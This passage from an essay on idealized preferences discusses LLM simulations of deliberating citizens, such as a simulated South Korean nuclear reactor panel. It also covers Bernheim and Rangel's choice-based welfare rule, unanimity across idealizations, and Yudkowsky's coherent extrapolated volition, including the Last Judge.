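The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the real participants also spent a weekend talking to supporters of the other party. Reading the briefing alone might not have softened their views. But those conversations can't explain why the models gave such different results for the effect of the same text.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, went further and had the simulated people talk to each other. In 2017 a South Korean panel deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers took 498 real records from the panel's first survey and gave each of six models the age, sex, province, occupation and party from every record. The simulated people read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the percentage in favor of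 resuming construction among those who took a side. The last column shows the results when the researchers repeated the exercise with an invented name for the plant.

| | Before information | After information | After debate | After debate, plant renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47% | 41% | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 39% | 49% | 51% |
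| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% | 43% |

The real panel favored resuming construction throughout, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. This happened even though all six models correctly answered, when asked directly, that the real panel had recommended resuming.

The debates seem to have had little effect on the outcome. When each simulated person could see only their own earlier remarks, the final figures differed by at most 9 points. The percentages also leave out the undecided, who made up 36% of the real panel at the start and 3% at the end. Many of these people were probably forming a view for the first time, like Dan in the tariff example. When simulated people could choose "undecided" at the start, between 11% and 67% did, depending on the model.

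Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their debates were much less extensive than three days with experts and moderators. The later surveys of the real panel are public only as totals, so nobody can check whether the right individuals changed sides in the debates. That matters because real deliberation changes individual views more than totals show. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in three deliberative polls changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together.

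### Where does the change come from?

When a simulated villager reads about the dam and changes his mind, the change could come from his own data, the model's training, or the wording of the prompt. A modeler can separate these sources by varying one at a time. Suppose she simulates two villagers with two models and two equally reasonable prompts, and gets these chances of opposing the dam after a simulated year of study.

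| | Model A, prompt 1 | Model A, prompt 2 | Model B, prompt 1 | Model B, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First villager | 80% | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Second villager | 75% | 65% | 35% | 25% |

Changing the villager moves the verdict by 5 points, changing the prompt by 10, and changing the model by 40. Statisticians would divide the variance of the eight numbers in proportion to the squares of these differences, attributing about 1% to the villager, 6% to the prompt and 93% to the model. She would attribute the verdict to the villager even though it depended almost entirely on the model.

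A real test would need many villagers with very different histories, since two similar people ought to get similar verdicts. It would also need repeated runs of the same prompt to measure chance variation. Jang and colleagues found that repeating a question changed 5% to 30% of answers, depending on the model.

No published study seems to have run the whole test on people who have reflected, but Jang and colleagues' results cover much of it. For the same 498 people, support for the reactors varied by 60 points depending on the model before any information, and by 18 points after the debate. Renaming the plant, which shouldn't matter to anyone's values, lowered final support by 26 points with GPT-6-luna and 17 with Claude-Haiku-5.5, but hardly changed it with three of the other models.

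Reminding the simulated people of their starting position in the prompt had an even larger effect. In a separate set of debates on Korean environmental and family policy, about half of them changed sides without this reminder. When the prompt restated their position in one line, almost none did with GPT-6-sol, and fewer did with every other model. Some reminder seems reasonable, because people remember what they think. But if one line determines whether anyone changes their mind, the simulation can't show how open to argument the real people are.

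Wali and Tayyab gave the simulated people Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess instead of the political briefing. With both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, hostility to the other party then fell by 0.75 points, more than three times the change among real people who had deliberated. It is hard to see what in a voter's data would predict such a change from reading unrelated articles. Adding any text to the prompt apparently shifts the answers, and a modeler who tested only the political briefing could mistake this shift for the effect of reflection.

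In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) redid part of an earlier study of ordinary survey answers with 66 defensible combinations of settings. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. His work also varied how much information the model had about each person, so it isn't a pure version of the test.

After the reactor debate, the spread among the models narrowed from 60 points to 18, but they converged on the opposite side from the real panel, so the narrowing doesn't show that reflection brings models closer to what the people would conclude. Models learn from much of the same text, so they can agree for reasons that have little to do with the people they simulate. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found this with Reddit users who had posted an opinion and said which replies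 changed their minds. Eight models judged the same replies and were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the people.

This is why the modeler also has to change the person and keep everything else the same. Jang and colleagues did something similar in their debates on Korean policy, starting some groups all on one side, some all on the other, and some evenly split. With GPT-6-sol, the groups ended close together on six of the seven questions, sometimes with a majority for a position that nobody had held at the start. With two other models, the starting mix affected the results on some questions. Good arguments might lead people to agree wherever they start, but a verdict that is the same for almost any starting group contains little information about the group.

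### What richer interviews could add

None of these tests of changing minds gave the models nearly as much information about each person as a two-hour interview would. Jang and colleagues used five facts about each person, and Wali and Tayyab used 13. A model with so little information has to fill in the rest from its training, so it isn't surprising that the training dominated. Pohl and colleagues got much better results by adding one relevant fact, the person's starting view, and a long interview could contain many more.

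People telling their life story often describe how they changed their minds. The villager might mention that he opposed a new road until he walked the route with a surveyor, or that he once trusted a company's promises about jobs and regretted it. These stories would be direct evidence about how he responds to new information, which according to the circularity argument is missing from uninformed behavior. Ordinary surveys record what he thinks at one moment, and rarely why. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) makes a similar case for open-ended answers, which capture the reasons behind a preference as well as the preference itself.

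A modeler could test whether such stories help. She could ask people about several occasions when they learned something important, hide the outcome of one, and see whether a twin built from the others predicts it. She could also interview people before a deliberative poll and check the twins' predictions afterwards, as she could with the regression's. The twins' predictions would have to be more accurate than predicting the average change for everyone. If swapping two people's interviews didn't change the predictions, she would know the interviews weren't contributing anything.

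This approach may have only modest success. People tend to remember their changes of mind as more reasonable than they were. Someone may have no past experience that resembles learning about a dam, and Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer certainly has none that resembles learning about AI. The model may also make poor use of the stories, just as Peng and colleagues' digital twins gained little accuracy from 500 answers. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues that simulated people lack an explicit model of how beliefs form, connect and change, so each answer can sound plausible without following from the others.

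Fine-tuning might help with this. In Park and colleagues' study, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% when the model also had the interviews and surveys. A modeler could similarly train a model on interviews with people who went through a deliberative poll and on their views before and after it. The model's predictions about learning would then depend more on real people who had learned something and less on its other training text. The modeler would still have to assume that the villager would respond as participants with similar interviews did. The regression relies on the same kind of assumption about people with similar traits. And the model would predict his view after a weekend like theirs, with the briefing and experts the organizers chose.

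## Can a verdict rest only on what different idealizations share?

A modeler could simulate many educations and act only on the conclusions they all lead to, so that her choice of education doesn't decide the villager's verdict. The engineers and the families lead him to opposite views of the dam, so she would conclude nothing about whether to build it, though she could still conclude that he doesn't want a dam that will burst.

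Requiring every idealization to agree is stricter than averaging statistical models. One model's high estimate can offset another's low one in an average, but a single idealization that yields a different verdict is enough to block a conclusion.

### A rule from economics

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed a rule of this kind for people whose choices depend on how and when someone asks them. They separate the options from the *frame*, which covers features such as the order of a list or the time of the decision. A frame may affect what people choose, but it isn't part of what they get. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be whatever a person would choose from a set of options *X* in frame *d*. Option *x* ranks above option *y* if

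*y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any admitted *X* and *d* where *X* contains both *x* and *y*

In other words, the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Bernheim and Rangel leave strawberry jam and no jam unranked rather than try to decide which choice was the mistake. Their rule still ranks strawberry above the other flavors, because the shopper never picks those when strawberry is available.

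The rule can't produce circular rankings. If it ranked *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, a person offered all three couldn't choose any of them, since a better one would always be available, yet people do choose something. The rule also never ranks what someone would pick from a set in an admitted situation below anything else in that set. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property makes fewer comparisons than theirs.

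Bernheim and Rangel can do all this without guessing what the person really wants, which is attractive because behavior alone reveals so little about values. But they still have to decide which choices to count. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking the wrong way. Nobody thinks these visitors want to be hit by a car, so Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which people misunderstood their options. They would identify those choices using evidence such as a test of what the person knew.

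That would exclude most of what the villager has said about the dam. For people with hardly any usable choices left, such as some people with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose decisions aren't suspect. A modeler who did this for the villager would be relying on informed people to stand in for him, as the regression does.

The modeler could instead use simulated educations as the frames. Bernheim and Rangel show that if each frame produces a complete ranking of the options, and any set of options can occur in any frame, their rule amounts to unanimity across frames. The rule would then rank *x* above *y* only if the villager prefers *x* to *y* after every education the modeler admits.

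### Four plans for the valley

Suppose the village has four options:

- A: a small dam that floods a few fields
- B: no dam
- C: the large dam
- D: selling the valley to the company and moving to the city

The modeler simulates three educations.

| How the villager spends the year | His ranking afterwards |
|---|---|
| Half with the engineers, half with the families | A > B > C > D |
| With the families | B > A > C > D |
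| With the engineers | A > C > B > D |

The three rankings agree on four of the six comparisons. In all three, the villager prefers A to C, and prefers A, B and C to D. No option ranks above A or B in all three, so neither can be ruled out. The modeler can't say whether he would want a dam, but she can tell the government that he would prefer a small one to the large one it has proposed.

Someone then points out that she never considered a year of working in the city. She simulates it, and the villager now ranks the options D > A > B > C. The only preference that all the rankings still share is A over C. D was last in every earlier ranking, but it is no longer ruled out, so A, B and D all remain candidates.

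She has to decide whether a year in the city is a way of reflecting on the valley's future or just a way of turning the villager into someone who likes cities. If she leaves out both that year and the year with the families, the two remaining rankings put A first, and she can say that the villager wants the small dam. If she admits an education that ends in D > C > B > A, she can conclude nothing. She still influences the verdict, but now by choosing which educations to admit rather than by choosing a single one. An extra education can only remove comparisons that the rankings share, so she can conclude less as she admits more educations.

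Asking the villager which educations to admit wouldn't remove her influence either, for a reason Bernheim and Rangel give about choices between choices. Suppose someone plans on Monday to skip dessert on Tuesday, but orders it when Tuesday comes. If we asked him in advance which decision should count, he would be answering at a distance from the dessert, as he did on Monday. His answer would be one more choice in one more frame, and we would need a reason other than his choices to give it priority.

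Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, criticizes a closely related rule for leaving too much undecided. He shows that even slight differences between a person's preferences in different frames can make every possible distribution of goods *Pareto optimal*, meaning that under the rule no change would help someone without hurting anyone. A small distortion in the economy would then call for no response. In the valley, suppose the villager would want a dam 40 meters high after one education and 44 after another, and in each case he likes a height less the further it is from his favorite. The rule can't exclude any height from 40 to 44, so the modeler can't recommend moving from 43 to 42. Bernheim and Rangel are less worried, because they prove that their rule approaches the ordinary economic standard as a person's inconsistencies shrink. In this example, the rule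 still excludes heights of 20 and 60 meters.

The modeler could settle more comparisons by accepting any that three of the four educations support. With full agreement she had only A over C, but with three out of four she gets all six comparisons and the complete ranking A > B > C > D. However, adding a near copy of an education changes nothing under unanimity, but it can matter once she counts educations. A second year in a similar city would reduce the support for A over D to three out of five. Counting can also produce a cycle. If the four rankings were A > B > C > D, B > C > D > A, C > D > A > B and D > A > B > C, three out of four would favor A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A.

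### When wishes cohere

CEV has to deal with disagreement between people as well as uncertainty about each of them. Yudkowsky describes the uncertainty in terms of spread (unpredictability), muddle (self-contradiction) and distance (how hard a wish would be to explain to the person now). Spread arises when a single procedure could have several outcomes for Fred, so that an AI might know only that he has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Disagreement between idealizations isn't quite the same, because it arises between different procedures, such as the villager's years with the engineers and those with the families.

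Extrapolated wishes *cohere* when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. The AI would consider the strength and clarity of a preference as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Arbital suggests that a minority who care deeply about animals could therefore protect them, as long as most other people gained little from harming them.

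Yudkowsky wants the AI to act only where wishes cohere because it is supposed to find out what humanity wants, and the answer may be "nothing in particular." Programmers who forced it to give another answer would be solving a different problem. In Arbital's example, people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone.

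Preventing something should also require less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. It is easier to respect a warning we don't understand than an instruction we don't understand, because following the warning usually leaves more options open.

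If the first extrapolation produces no agreement, Yudkowsky would let the AI extrapolate further or try one alternative order for the steps before giving up. Arbital adds that a method which finds no agreement even about the paperclips is probably silly, and its designers should rethink it. That seems sensible, but the designers would then be using the agreement they already expect to decide which methods to keep, and some of the agreement they eventually report would come from this selection. Arbital recognizes the danger of trying a dozen definitions, since the one that finally passes might only be the first whose flaws are all hidden.

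### Would reflection converge?

Requiring unanimity would rule out few verdicts if nearly all good ways of reflecting led to the same conclusions. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to hope they would. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which people would correct if they knew more and thought longer. He also argues that hateful wishes tend to cancel out, because two groups that hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who cared about everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, support each other.

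People with equally good intentions can still disagree about what would help. The engineers and the families may both want the best for the village. More facts would settle whether the dam will flood the school, but not how much a school matters compared with electricity. If people differ about that at the start, they could still differ when they know everything.

It is also hard to say which procedures should converge. A modeler might find that ten educations lead to the same verdict, but she chose which ten to simulate. Giving the simulated villager a thousand years to think instead of one wouldn't help much, because she would still have to decide how he spends them. The educations could also agree for a bad reason. If they all included the same egoist novel, the villager would end up as an egoist each time, and the agreement would show only how persuasive the novel is.

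Partial agreement may be enough for many purposes. In both deliberative polls that discussed baby bonds, Democrats' support for them fell, but it ended at very different levels. So we can be more confident that this kind of discussion lowers support than about how much it does. In the valley, the first three educated villagers disagree about dams, but all of them would advise the present villager against selling to the company. If he is tempted by its offer, he has a good reason to listen to them, even though they can't tell him which of the other plans is best. He can think that each of them understands the offer better than he does without knowing which is his true self.

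How long someone should wait for full convergence depends partly on what they already believe. Dan had no view on the tariff, so he gives up little by leaving the question open until more ways of reflecting agree. A woman who has thought for years about cruelty to animals and firmly opposes it gives up more. If she treats the question as open because her idealized selves are divided, she stops defending something she cares about.

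### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Idealizations may also agree because their designers made the same assumptions. All six language models that simulated the South Korean reactor panel reached the opposite conclusion from the actual participants, so a modeler who relied on the models' agreement would have confidently reported the wrong result.

Suppose each of five idealizations has a 20% chance of wrongly preferring the small dam to no dam. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five make this mistake is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if there is also a 10% chance that all five share a false assumption that leads to the same mistake, the chance of a unanimous error is at least 10%, even if we add fifty more idealizations built on that assumption.

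The modeler can do better by asking people who disagree with her to design some of the educations. If the company and the families each submit one, and both educated villagers prefer the small dam to the large one, their agreement is less likely to come from a shared bias. But if a verdict requires unanimity, anyone who likes things as they are can block every conclusion by submitting a strange enough education. Someone would have to exclude such entries, which requires an idea of which educations are reasonable.

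### Doing nothing is also a choice

The government has to choose an option for the valley even if the idealizations disagree. The first three educations don't settle whether A or B is better, so a government that acts only on agreement won't act. Since the village has no dam now, the result is B, "no dam", even though the villager prefers B to A after only one of the three educations. If the small dam already existed, the same rule would keep it. If the large dam existed, the rule would support replacing it with the small one. By waiting for agreement, the modeler makes the choice between A and B depend on what already exists.

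Requiring every idealization to agree favors whoever benefits from the present arrangement. If even one idealization opposes a dam, the family that doesn't want it prevails over the family that wants its electric light. Yudkowsky noticed a similar problem while writing his essay. If the AI needed very broad agreement before changing its own rules, humanity could get stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He therefore decided that his rules about coherence belonged in the starting design only if they didn't cause such inertia.

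Favoring the status quo may be reasonable when a mistake would be hard to undo. A village without a dam can build one next year, but it can't easily recover a flooded valley. Yudkowsky similarly wants the AI to leave options open where humanity's direction depends on decisions people haven't yet made. But waiting can also cause permanent losses, since a child who grows up without a lamp to study by doesn't get those years back when the village later agrees to the dam.

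A better reply is to use agreement to narrow the options and some other procedure to choose among those that remain. Arbital gives the example of two people who both want juice when you can bring only one kind. Its answer is to look for a kind they both like and, if there isn't one, to flip a coin or do something similar. In the valley, the modeler could drop C and D and let the villagers vote between A and B. The villagers would still be uninformed, but they would be choosing between plans that none of her three educations had ruled out. Nobody would have to describe the winner as what the villagers would all have wanted on reflection.

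### Letting people reject the result

The modeler could also show the villagers her verdict and let them reject it. Yudkowsky discusses a version of this for CEV, in which a "Last Judge" looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the AI, so the programmers can't adjust the result to suit themselves. In Arbital's version, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the judge says no, so that nobody learns anything else about the outcome.

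Both texts also explain why a rejection might be a mistake. Yudkowsky asks what Americans in 1800 would have thought of America in 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks inspect the future their AI has planned and are horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refuse to inspect it, a programming error might turn their world into paperclips.

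When a low-information person like the villager rejects a verdict, his rejection is partly uninformed, since he hasn't had the education that led to the verdict. But it can still be evidence about what he would conclude on reflection if he would reject wrong verdicts more often than right ones. Suppose he would reject 80% of wrong verdicts and 50% of right ones. If the modeler thought her verdict had an even chance of being wrong, his rejection should raise that to about 62%. If he would reject 80% of both, she learns nothing from his answer.

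She could measure this by showing each villager two verdicts with the reasons for them, one based on his own data and one based on a neighbor's, without telling him which is which. Both should contradict his present opinion, or he might choose the one closer to it. If villagers pick out their own verdicts no more often than chance, their rejections are poor evidence about whether she has extrapolated their views correctly.

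The reasons they give may be more useful than the rejections. If the villager says the engineers' map shows the spring in the wrong place, she can go and look. If he says his parents' graves are in the valley and nobody asked about them, he has told her about something he values that her data missed. Neither objection requires him to understand dams. If he only says he doesn't trust the company, she can ask whether he would reject the same plan from someone else.

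Rejection could also matter for reasons unrelated to evidence. The villager will have to live in the valley, so he may be entitled to refuse a plan someone else worked out for him, even if the model is right about what he would conclude on reflection. A modeler who accepts this is respecting his present wishes instead of his reflective verdict, and she should say so. His refusal would also restore the previous arrangement, so a right to reject has the same bias toward the present as a unanimity requirement.

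How much the villagers can do with that right depends on how often they may use it. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts at a starting design. He counts this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since choosing one of three possibilities takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, yes-or-no answers. Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits, and he regards trying that many designs to find one they like as a kind of gerrymandering. A modeler who keeps revising her verdict until the villagers stop objecting has the same problem. She may end up with the verdict she has learned to explain most persuasively, so she should fix the number of attempts before she shows them the first verdict.
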